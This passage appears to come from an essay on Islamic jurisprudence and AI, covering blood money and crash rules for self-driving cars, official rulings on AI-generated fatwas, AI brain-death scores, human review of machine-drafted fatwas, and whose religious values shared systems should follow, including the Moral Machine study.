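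Money is also only part of what Islamic law requires. The Quran (4:92) tells a person who kills a believer by mistake to compensate the family and, as expiation, to free a slave or else fast for two consecutive months. Hanafi jurists require this expiation only from direct killers, while Shafi'i jurists extend it to indirect ones. Although a company can pay the compensation, it cannot fast. Most jurists hold that when several people kill someone together, each owes a separate expiation, so a Shafi'i mufti might tell every engineer whose negligence contributed to the death to fast for two months.

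Even when a crash rule works as designed, the car's maker could owe compensation every time the car follows the rule and kills someone. Suppose a jurist permits the car to swerve away from three people, and it kills the one person in the next lane. The permission does not cancel the debt to that person's family. According to another maxim in the Mejelle, necessity does not extinguish someone else's right, so a starving man may eat another person's food but has to pay for it later.

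### What blood money measures

The compensation for a death is called blood money (diya). The classical amount for a Muslim man is 100 camels or a fixed sum in gold or silver. The four Sunni schools halve it for a woman, although a few early jurists disagreed, and they differ over Jews and Christians living under Muslim protection:

| Victim | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
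| Muslim man | 100 camels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Muslim woman | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Jewish or Christian man | 100 | 50 | 33⅓ | 50 |

Iran keeps the classical scale of blood money but pays out on a different one. Its 2013 penal code sets a woman's blood money at half a man's, but a public fund pays her family the difference. The code also gives Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians the same amount as Muslims, by a decision of the supreme leader. For road deaths, a 2016 law requires insurers to ignore the victim's sex and religion. The judiciary announces the full amount every year, and for the year that began in March 2025 it was 16 billion rials. A woman's death in a crash should therefore cost the insurer 16 billion rials, although her blood money under the code is 8 billion.

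It might seem that a programmer could read these figures as the value of a life and enter them into the weighted sum of a crash rule. Classical law gives several reasons not to. The scale also covers injuries, and a person who loses the sight of both eyes is due the full amount for a death. Someone who loses both sight and hearing is due it twice:

`death:               100 camels`
`blind and deaf:      100 + 100 = 200 camels`

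A car that minimised blood money would rather kill a pedestrian than leave him alive, blind and deaf.

The sums also change for reasons unrelated to the victim. In Iran, blood money rises by a third if the act and the death both take place in one of the four sacred months. A program that valued lives by blood money would treat a man's life as worth a third more in Muharram than in the month after it. All four Sunni schools allow the execution of a man who murders a woman, the same penalty as for murdering a man, even though her family receives half as much blood money if she dies in an accident. Blood money settles a debt after a death, which the family may waive, and paying it in advance does not give anyone permission to kill.

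The compensation figures could still influence a car's crash decisions without any jurist's approval. If a maker trained its software to reduce legal costs, the software would learn to favour hitting people whose families would receive less. Iran's rule for insurers removes most of that incentive, which gives even jurists who keep the classical amounts a good reason to support equal payment. A regulator could go further and ban makers from using expected compensation in crash rules.

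### Official statements on AI and fatwas

In November 2026 Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs held a meeting of fatwa boards in Istanbul. Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026) reports that 100 representatives from 52 countries attended, including government ministers, muftis and heads of fatwa councils. Their closing declaration, quoted in Yeni Asya's *Haktan yana durun* (2026), accepts AI applications as research tools but not as a fatwa authority. The delegates said people should not take fatwas from these applications because they lack the methods of ijtihad and fatwa, knowledge of context, and human responsibility.

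Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ruled in September 2025 that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for fatwas. He was answering someone who wrote that he often took religious questions to several of them. The ruling, Dar Al-Ifta's *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* ("The ruling on using AI applications to seek fatwas"), permits the use of AI in principle and judges each use by the purpose it serves. But Ayyad held that no program so far has a mufti's full training and flexibility, or takes account of the time, place and particular circumstances of each case.

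The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has been less specific. Its May 2025 Doha resolution permits AI under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, protection of people's rights, and honesty and transparency in its use. None of the six deals with fatwas, but that August the Academy sent a delegation to Dar al-Ifta's conference in Cairo on the mufti in the age of AI, where the Academy's director of research presented a paper on training muftis (International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2025)).

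Some of the reasons in these statements are likely to last longer than others. Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's advisory committee, explained the argument from circumstances on Egyptian television in July 2026. According to Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء (فيديو)* (2026), he said a program may report the jurists' views correctly and still be unfit to choose among them, because the right answer depends on the person asking. For example, a diabetic on insulin and a student with an exam might both ask whether they may skip the Ramadan fast.

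A developer could build a program that asks for such facts before it answers, and Ayyad's "so far" allows for that possibility. The argument from method also allows for better programs, since it rests partly on error rates that have been falling. A mufti may also notice things a questioner would never type, such as fear of a husband standing nearby, though muftis who answer by telephone or letter miss many of these too.

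Better software could address every one of these reasons except human responsibility, because even a model that never made a mistake would not be answerable to God. Classical jurists considered what a mufti owes when a mistake causes damage. Al-Nawawi reports an opinion from Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1027, about a person who destroys property on the strength of a fatwa that turns out to contradict a definitive text. The mufti pays if he was qualified. If he wasn't, he owes nothing, because the questioner was careless in asking him. Al-Nawawi had doubts about this rule. Applied to chatbots, it would be harsh on the people who rely on them, since they would bear the loss themselves.

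### The case for a research aid

All of these bodies leave room for jurists to use the software. Ayyad writes in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* that he wants to "harmoniously integrate artificial intelligence" into the issuing of fatwas. *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*, the Cairo conference's closing statement from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, calls for muftis who are both deeply learned and skilled with technology. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* also accepts AI as a support for scholarly research but rejects it as a mufti.

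There is a strong practical case for using programs in a mufti's research. A mufti who gets a question about a new kind of insurance could ask a program to find every earlier ruling on similar contracts, group them by school and point out where his own office has contradicted itself. This might take a person a week. The program's mistakes also do less harm here, because he can open the cited page and see whether the passage is there. Omissions are harder for him to catch, because he has no page to check for an opinion the program failed to find.

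But demand will push fatwa offices to use software for more than research. The delegates in Istanbul complained that digital technology is causing confusion over fatwas in Muslim societies, and urged official bodies to become more visible online and make their fatwas easier to obtain. To compete with chatbots, an office has to answer many questions quickly. The obvious way is to have software draft the fatwas and a mufti approve them.

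### When a machine supplies the fact

A machine can also influence a ruling without giving one. Ahmad's subject is software that looks for signs of consciousness in patients with severe brain injuries. Researchers developed it for living patients, but he writes that they are increasingly evaluating it as a way to confirm brain death. He imagines an output of this kind:

`irreversible loss of integrative brain function:   87%`
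`residual activity:                                 13%`

Whether these numbers matter depends on what jurists rule counts as death. Some accept brain death as death, and Ahmad places the Academy's 1980s resolution broadly in this group. Others hold that a person lives as long as the heart beats, so no brain measurement could change their answer. A third group declines to give a binding ruling, because the Quran (17:85) says people know little about the soul.

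For jurists in the first group, the next question is how good the evidence is. Islamic law ranks belief, from strongest to weakest, as certainty, dominant probability, doubt and conjecture. It reserves the term bayyina for proof strong enough for grave matters such as certifying a death. Ahmad places the software's score above doubt but below bayyina, because the software gives only a probability, measures the brain and not the soul, and was trained mostly on European and North American patients.

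Under the duty of precaution, the more protective conclusion prevails when there is doubt about a life, so the 13% means the doctor should not certify the death. This is sensible if the score is well calibrated, because about 26 of 200 patients with the same output would have residual activity. But Ahmad points out that a doctor with a vague unease could once settle the matter by professional judgment, whereas a doctor with a number in the patient's file has to justify the decision. Software that reports its uncertainty may therefore make it harder to withdraw treatment.

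Taken strictly, the duty would let any remaining doubt block certification. Few well-calibrated models would ever report exactly 0%, so patients would stay on ventilators until their hearts stopped. Jurists in the first group would then have adopted the second group's position without meaning to. They need to set a threshold and compare it with the error rate of the bedside examination that doctors use now, which also isn't zero.

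Earlier cases suggest how jurists might proceed. In 2002 the Muslim World League's fiqh council in Mecca accepted that DNA tests give certain or nearly certain results, but ruled that they should support, not replace, the established ways of proving paternity. To diagnose brain death, Saudi Arabia requires a recording of the brain's electrical activity as well as a clinical examination. In both cases the new test became supporting evidence, and Ahmad suggests a similar category for the AI score. Keeping such a rule current would be difficult, since the Fiqh Council of North America spent two years on its 2018 opinion on organ donation, while developers can replace a model in months.

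### Does a human still decide?

Suppose a fatwa office receives 1,000 questions a day, software drafts all the answers, and one mufti approves them in an eight-hour shift. He has about 29 seconds for each. If 50 of the drafts are wrong and he notices 20 of them, 30 mistaken opinions go out under his name. With ten muftis, each would have almost five minutes per question, which is enough to read the draft properly and sometimes to ask the questioner for more details.

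The single mufti technically satisfies every official statement, because a qualified human being has issued the fatwa and is answerable for it. Because he signs it, a questioner knows whom to blame, and fear of God may lead him to demand fewer drafts and more time. But his position is much like that of the robotaxi passenger under al-Ansari's rule, who is liable for something he hardly controls. Jurists also regard giving a fatwa without knowledge as a sin in itself, so a mufti who signs a draft he has not examined may be doing wrong even when the draft is correct.

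A low rejection rate doesn't show whether a mufti is really checking the software's drafts. If he accepts 999 out of 1,000, the software may be excellent, or he may have stopped reading. His office could find out by secretly adding 20 drafts with known mistakes to the day's work and withdrawing them before they reached anyone. If he approved 15 of them, the software would be deciding in practice, and the office would need to give him fewer questions.

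It also matters whether the person is answering the right question. Ahmad discusses programs that predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, based on the patient's past decisions and values. In the Islamic law he describes, a guardian has to decide what the law requires and what serves the patient's good. The physician has a separate duty of care, and a jurist advises in complex cases. A guardian who approves the program's prediction has not decided the questions the law requires him to decide.

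It also matters whether people judge a case before or after they see the machine's output. A doctor who sees "87%" before examining a patient is likely to find what the number led her to expect, and a mufti who starts by reading a fluent draft may never think of a question the draft leaves out. If the doctor has to record her findings before the software displays its score, any disagreement between them becomes visible and someone has to resolve it. The mufti could write short answers to a sample of each day's questions before opening the drafts. For a crash rule, engineers could go through sample crashes with a jurist, who would decide each one before seeing what the program would do.

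## Whose religious values should a system follow?

A program should follow its user's values when its decision affects only the user, and a public rule when the decision puts other people at risk. An app that checks food labels can apply Hanafi rules for one customer and Shafi'i rules for the next. A self-driving car should follow a rule that the people in its path had some chance to influence. Muslims have long disagreed about how far a believer may choose among the schools, and Islamic law has a way to settle such disagreements when everyone needs one answer. That method is less helpful when some of the people affected are not Muslims.

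### Choosing among the schools

In 1987 the Muslim World League's Islamic Fiqh Academy, which meets in Mecca, declared that the differences between the schools of Islamic law are a mercy and not a defect. Its members reasoned that a limited set of texts cannot cover every new situation, so jurists have to use analogy, and careful jurists will reach different results. A community that finds one school's ruling too hard can look for an easier one in another school. The members did not extend this tolerance to differences of creed, which they blamed for catastrophes in Muslim countries.

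Jurists have been stricter about individuals who move between schools. Al-Nawawi reports the view that anyone who is not a qualified jurist must keep to one school, because otherwise he could pick the easiest ruling from each and escape every duty. In another work, al-Nawawi prefers to let a believer ask any qualified jurist, as long as he doesn't go looking for dispensations.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993) permits a person to follow an easier ruling if six conditions are met. Jurists must recognise the opinion as a serious one, and the person must face real hardship. He must be able to judge the matter or rely on someone who can. He may not use the ruling as a trick or to reach an unlawful goal, and he must feel at ease in taking it. A program could check an opinion against a list of recognised ones, but only the user knows whether his hardship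 is real and whether he feels at ease with the ruling.

The same resolution forbids several kinds of talfiq, which means combining parts of different schools' rulings. One kind produces a result that no qualified jurist has approved, and software could do this by accident. Suppose a slaughterer deliberately leaves out God's name, and cuts the windpipe and both blood vessels but misses the gullet:

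| Test | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Easiest rule for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name deliberately left out | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gullet missed | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Verdict** | **Unlawful** | **Unlawful** | **Lawful** |

A program that picks the easiest rule for each test accepts a bird that both schools reject. To prevent this, a programmer can run each school's tests from start to finish and compare only the verdicts:

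`wrong:  lawful IF some school accepts the name AND some school accepts the cut`
`right:  lawful IF some school accepts both the name and the cut`

Even the corrected program lets a user pick the most lenient school at every meal, which is what al-Nawawi feared. A developer could have the program ask for the user's school once and show the other schools' rulings only on request. That would discourage users from switching schools for an easier ruling, but wouldn't prevent it. A stricter design would achieve little, because half the conditions depend on the user's state of mind.

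Diet is a fairly easy case because the person who chooses the rule also eats the meal. If a scanner uses the wrong school's limit on alcohol in flavourings, nobody else breaks a religious rule, and the same is true of a prayer-time setting. The choice is harder, but not always impossible, when people share a system. A hospital kitchen that serves patients who follow different schools of Islamic law can buy only meat that meets every school's requirements, and pay more for it. A car can't satisfy everyone this way, because one Islamic crash rule requires it to swerve in the same situation where the other requires it to stay in its lane.

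### When a judge's decision ends the disagreement

Jurists have a maxim for disputes that people cannot leave open: the decision of the hakim removes the disagreement. In *Qa'idat Hukm al-Hakim Yarfa' al-Khilaf*, a Qatar University study of the maxim, Rashid and Qatami explain that a hakim is anyone with the authority to issue judgments. The word usually means a judge, and sometimes a ruler.

One example is a man who tells a woman, "If I marry you, you are divorced", and then marries her. Some jurists hold that the divorce takes effect as soon as they marry, and others that his words had no effect because she was not yet his wife. If a judge upholds the marriage, a judge who takes the opposite view may not undo it. But the scholarly argument continues, and a mufti who thinks such divorces are valid may still say so to another couple until a judge rules on their case.

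The hakim must be a Muslim and a mukallaf (a person legally accountable under Islamic law), of good character and expert in the law. His decision is invalid if it contradicts a clear text or a consensus. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, also held that judges' decisions do not apply to worship, so on his view no court could settle which angle of the sun marks dawn. But Rashid and Qatami count the temporary closing of mosques during the Covid-19 pandemic as an application of the maxim.

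They regard elected parliaments and constitutional courts as its modern form. This stretches the maxim a good deal, because a judge decides between two parties after the event, while a parliament decides for everyone beforehand. The Ottomans had already gone part of the way, since the Mejelle allowed the sultan to order judges to follow one jurist's opinion on a disputed point.

Suppose the parliament of a Muslim country requires cars to stay in their lane. A jurist who favours swerving could keep teaching his view, but he would have to accept the law on the road. If parliament required swerving instead, a jurist who considered it murder could reply that the law contradicts the Quran's ban on killing and so doesn't settle the dispute. He would have some support, because several Maliki jurists claimed a consensus against killing one person to save another. The maxim is therefore a firmer basis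 for a law that keeps the car in its lane than for one that makes it swerve.

No one holds the position of hakim (ruler or judge) for a product sold worldwide. The caliphate ended in 1924, and for centuries before that no caliph had ruled all Muslims. In practice, the manufacturer decides by choosing the default setting, but a company is not a mukallaf (a person accountable under Islamic law), and no public authority has appointed it to judge.

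The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah is the nearest candidate for an authority whose rulings a system could follow. Its *IIFA Resolutions Ebook 2024* (2024) describes its method as collective ijtihad, in which jurists from several schools work with specialists. Such a group could ask engineers what a car can detect before ruling on what it should do. But the Academy's resolutions bind nobody until a government adopts them, and it has no authority over a pedestrian who isn't a Muslim.

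The remaining option is to let each national government decide for its own territory. This works tolerably for cars, since a car is always on some country's road, but badly for a chatbot that one company runs for users in a hundred countries. A chatbot doesn't need a settled answer, though, because it can describe the disagreement and let the user choose.

### Five rules for a shared road

Suppose a Muslim woman is riding in her self-driving car towards a border. She accepts al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship and wants the car to stay in its lane whatever happens. The law on her side requires this too, but the law on the other side requires the car to minimise expected deaths. The crash from the earlier example, with three people ahead and one in the next lane, could happen on either side. This time the person in the next lane is a non-Muslim pedestrian, whose risk of dying if the car swerves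 is again 60%.

| What decides | Before the border | After the border | Risk to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal rule of fewest deaths | Swerve | Swerve | 60% |
| The law of the place | Stay | Swerve | None, then 60% |
| The owner's setting | Stay | Stay | None |
| The local majority's view | Probably swerve | Probably swerve | Probably 60% |
| A coin toss | Either | Either | 30% |

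The owner's setting is the safest for this pedestrian but the hardest to justify to the three people ahead, who would probably die because of a stranger's religious opinion. The pedestrian's religion makes no difference in any row, and would matter only if someone wrote it into the rule.

Under a universal rule, nobody would lose protection by crossing a border, and a manufacturer would have only one program to test. Such a rule also fits the view of most Muslims, and most utilitarians, that the truth about killing is the same everywhere. But people disagree about which rule is universally correct. Pölzler (2021) points out in *The Relativistic Car* that utilitarians, Kantians and others each propose their own, so whoever programs the car runs a high risk of moral error.

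In practice, the countries that make the cars would choose the values they follow. Pölzler names the United States, Germany and Japan, and uses the term "moral colonialism" for the worry that a small part of humanity would impose its views on the rest. China now belongs on the list too, since a Chinese company runs robotaxis in Abu Dhabi.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub responds to Western dominance by proposing to judge AI by several ethical traditions instead of one. This is a good way to review a product. A regulator could ask Muslim, Kantian and utilitarian reviewers to assess the same medical system and publish all three reports. For a self-driving car, using several standards improves the debate, but someone must still choose a rule because the car can follow only one at a time. The Muslim reviewers would also have to agree on a position, and Elmahjub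 and Raquib already disagree about what the standard Islamic values are.

If local law decides, everyone on a road is under the same rule, and courts can enforce it. Muslims have a religious reason to accept this arrangement. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy held in *Traffic Accidents* (1993) that sharia obliges people to obey traffic regulations that do not contradict it, because a government makes them for the public good. Dawn reported that Abdulaziz al-Shaikh, then Saudi Arabia's Grand Mufti, called jumping a red light a "major sin". For a non-Muslim country, jurists usually base the duty to obey on the promise a Muslim makes by entering. The woman in the example could therefore let her car swerve after the border if her mufti thought the law there did not contradict sharia, or leave the car at home if he thought it did.

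The main weakness of this option is that the law usually has no rule to follow. When Pölzler wrote, driverless cars had been running in Phoenix for more than a year without any law on whom they should hit. Kasap notes that the European Union's AI Act does not specify what systems should do in an unavoidable accident either.

The German ethics commission of 2017 set out 20 principles, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises. The principles put human life before property and forbid crash rules based on personal attributes. But the commission left open whether a car may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many, the question raised by the woman's car. Muslim governments could use fiqh to settle this, and Olalekan expects the Gulf states in particular to want Islamic principles in their laws on self-driving cars. These governments would then have to choose between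 al-Ghazali's ruling and the welfare-based reading.

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that each user set an "ethical knob", which runs from putting others first to putting oneself first. This suits a religion in which each mukallaf answers to God for his own acts, and it would spare the manufacturer the decision. But the knob controls what happens to other people. Islamweb's *Traffic Laws and Permissibility of Violating Them* is a fatwa for someone who wanted to ignore traffic rules when he was sure it was safe. It rejects reliance on drivers' personal judgment because their circumstances and assessments vary.

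Personal settings can also leave everyone worse off. In a hypothetical city of a million people who all own a car and also walk, a passenger-first setting in every car would save 10 passengers a year and kill 30 more pedestrians. Each owner who chooses it lowers her own yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, whatever the others do. But if they all choose it, each also faces an extra risk of 3 in 100,000 on foot. Kasap wants compulsory settings soon because cars that protect their occupants could win the market before any law exists.

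However, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) warns that requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths might increase deaths overall, if buyers refused them and kept driving more dangerous cars.

A restricted knob would avoid most of these problems. It would let an owner who is alone in her car take more risk herself, for instance by setting the car to hit a wall rather than a pedestrian, but would never let her shift risk onto anyone else.

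### The relativistic car

The rule could also come from public opinion. Pölzler gives the fullest version of this idea with his "relativistic car", which does whatever most people in the surrounding society believe is right. It ignores the beliefs of its owner and of the manufacturer's country because its decisions can determine whether local people live or die. In his example, a car drives from Russia into China, where people care less about sparing the young. When it crosses the border, it starts giving less weight to saving a boy who is crossing against the light, and it reverses this change when it returns to Russia.

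People would probably accept such cars sooner, and the benefits of safer traffic would arrive earlier. All cars in one society would still act alike, so they would not work against each other in a pile-up. Programmers would also face an empirical question instead of a philosophical one, since they would only have to find out what people believe.

Basing a car's rules on what most people in a society believe is also difficult. Someone has to decide whether Bavaria counts as a society or only Germany does, how large the majority must be, and whether a gut reaction counts as a belief. A majority might also want cars to spare men before women, or members of one race before another. Pölzler would exclude such rules by adding a few limits that apply everywhere. He presents the car as an idea worth exploring but does not endorse it.

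If polls decided how a self-driving car behaves, a car in a devout Muslim country would do what most people there believe God commands, but only because they believe it. If a later poll went the other way, the car's behavior would change, but no mufti would change a ruling on killing for that reason. Jurists let local custom settle some matters, such as what counts as a fair wage, but not whom a person may kill.

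### What the Moral Machine measured

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants began in June 2016, when researchers launched an online game. In the game, a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and players click on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

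A session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors:

- human beings or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans, larger groups and the young. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Since one side always dies, they spared the young about three times in four. They cared little whether the car had to swerve, which is the distinction on which the duty-based Islamic rule depends.

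Awad and colleagues then gave each of 130 countries a profile of nine scores and used a program to group similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Southern cluster contained Latin America and some places with French influence. The Eastern cluster included Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as Japan and Taiwan. Its players had a weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status than players in the other two clusters.

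Islamic law can hardly explain that grouping, because Japan and Taiwan have few Muslims. Respect for the old is a more likely reason, since players from collectivist cultures as a whole gave less priority to the young. Lester (2019), in *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, also advised caution in drawing broad conclusions from the clusters.

The sample was weakest for the largest Muslim countries. Players were volunteers with internet access and an interest in the subject, and a country needed only 100 of them to be included. The site offered Arabic and nine other languages, but not Indonesian, Urdu, Bengali, Persian or Turkish, so many players in those countries had to rely on a foreign language or on the pictures. The 20 characters, listed in the supplement by Awad and colleagues, include a doctor, a criminal and a cat, but none has a religion, so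 the game could not show whether a Muslim player would favour a Muslim pedestrian.

Even a perfect sample would reveal preferences, not religious law. Jurists derive rulings from texts, and the consensus that counts as a source of law is that of scholars. Classical law sets the same blood money for a child as for an old man, so a player in Riyadh who spares the child is expressing his own sympathies. Religious commitment also made little difference to the answers. Among the 492,921 players who filled in a questionnaire, the more religious were slightly more inclined to save humans over pets and slightly less concerned about jaywalking, but none of the nine preferences reversed.

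The results also conflict with the German rules, which forbid any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that refuses to favour children will need to explain that decision when a self-driving car kills children, but they did not conclude that governments should follow public opinion.

Later research weakened the case for ranking people at all. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out that the game forced players to discriminate. When they added the option of treating both sides equally, most people chose it. That year the Moral Machine team also published answers to three classic trolley problems from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, more people would divert a tram onto one person than would push a man off a bridge to stop it, though the share who accepted each sacrifice varied widely between countries. People in all these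 countries seem to distinguish between harming someone as a side effect and using someone as a means, which would support the Hazon Ish and the doctrine of double effect better than it supports simple counting.

Engineers have moved towards sharing out risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a program designed to distribute risk fairly among everyone on the road, in line with recommendations by a European Commission expert group. This avoids asking who deserves to live, but someone still has to decide how much extra total risk to accept in exchange for a fairer distribution.

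### Is any rule neutral?

Neither tossing a coin nor always braking in the lane is neutral between religious views. A Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist could all accept a coin toss without accepting each other's beliefs, and it gives each group the same chance. But using one means taking a position on whether numbers matter, because in the border example more people die on average than if the car always swerved. It also conflicts with both Islamic crash rules, since the car sometimes swerves and sometimes doesn't. Always braking in the lane sounds like ordinary driving, but it gives the same result as al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship.

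Secular defaults in general aren't neutral either. The Arab News opinion piece *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate* complains that Western technology hubs "often treat religion with suspicion". But a system can be biased without hostility to religion. If a banking assistant recommends the savings account with the highest interest, its recommendation rests on the assumption that interest is harmless. A car that minimises deaths gives no weight to the preservation of religion, which al-Shatibi ranked above life.

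A secular rule and a religious one may not be equally suitable for a public road. A pedestrian of any faith or none can dispute the claim that fewer deaths are better, but a non-Muslim can't argue with a revelation she doesn't accept. Muslims may fairly answer that requiring secular reasons makes them do all the work of translating their religious reasons into secular terms. In a 2006 essay that Elmahjub cites in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Jürgen Habermas argued that citizens may use religious language in public debate, but that the state must justify its laws in terms open to everyone, and that secular citizens should help with the translating.

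Al-Ghazali's ruling is easy to turn into a rule that a car should not steer into someone who was safe. Other ideas lose more of their meaning when restated for machines. Kadous (2026), responding to a constitution written for an AI model, gives the first purpose of Islamic law as "Preservation of the ethical system", where al-Ghazali lists religion. Almost anyone could support that version, but it would not specifically require a program to protect prayer.

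### The fear of a state religion in software

If governments set the rule, some may use it to favour certain groups. Pölzler reports a warning from Udo Di Fabio, the former constitutional judge who led the German commission, that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. A government could favour a religion just as easily. It could order every religious app in the country to show one school's rulings, or require cars to be programmed to give priority to members of one faith.

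According to Muslim historians, an Abbasid caliph offered to impose Malik's *Muwatta* on the whole empire, but Malik refused because the Prophet's companions had carried different reports to different provinces. Software would have made such an order much more effective. Under the maxim that an official ruling settles a legal dispute, jurists who lose can still teach their view and people can still learn it. But a Shia user whose app shows only Sunni rulings may never find out that the app omits Shia ones. Tampering with a car's rules would be even harder to detect, particularly if they changed with every update.

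A government could reduce the danger by limiting legislation to conduct that puts others at risk, and by publishing each crash rule with test cases that outsiders can run. Muslims have a religious reason to want that limit, since the jurist al-Qarafi held that judges could not rule on worship.

A public rule's stability depends on why people accept it. In a talk recorded at the University of Oxford (2025), the speaker described three ways to treat an author from across the divide between Islamic and Western thought: as an enemy, as a partner in a truce, or as a participant in an overlapping consensus. A truce over crash rules would last only until one side had the votes to change them. A consensus is possible on braking first, hitting property rather than people, and ignoring the victim's religion, because Muslims, Kantians and utilitarians can each support these rules for their own reasons.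 Ignoring religion would require some jurists to give up distinctions that classical law made. Muslims disagree as much as everyone else about whether one person may die to save three, so a parliament would have to decide that question by a vote.
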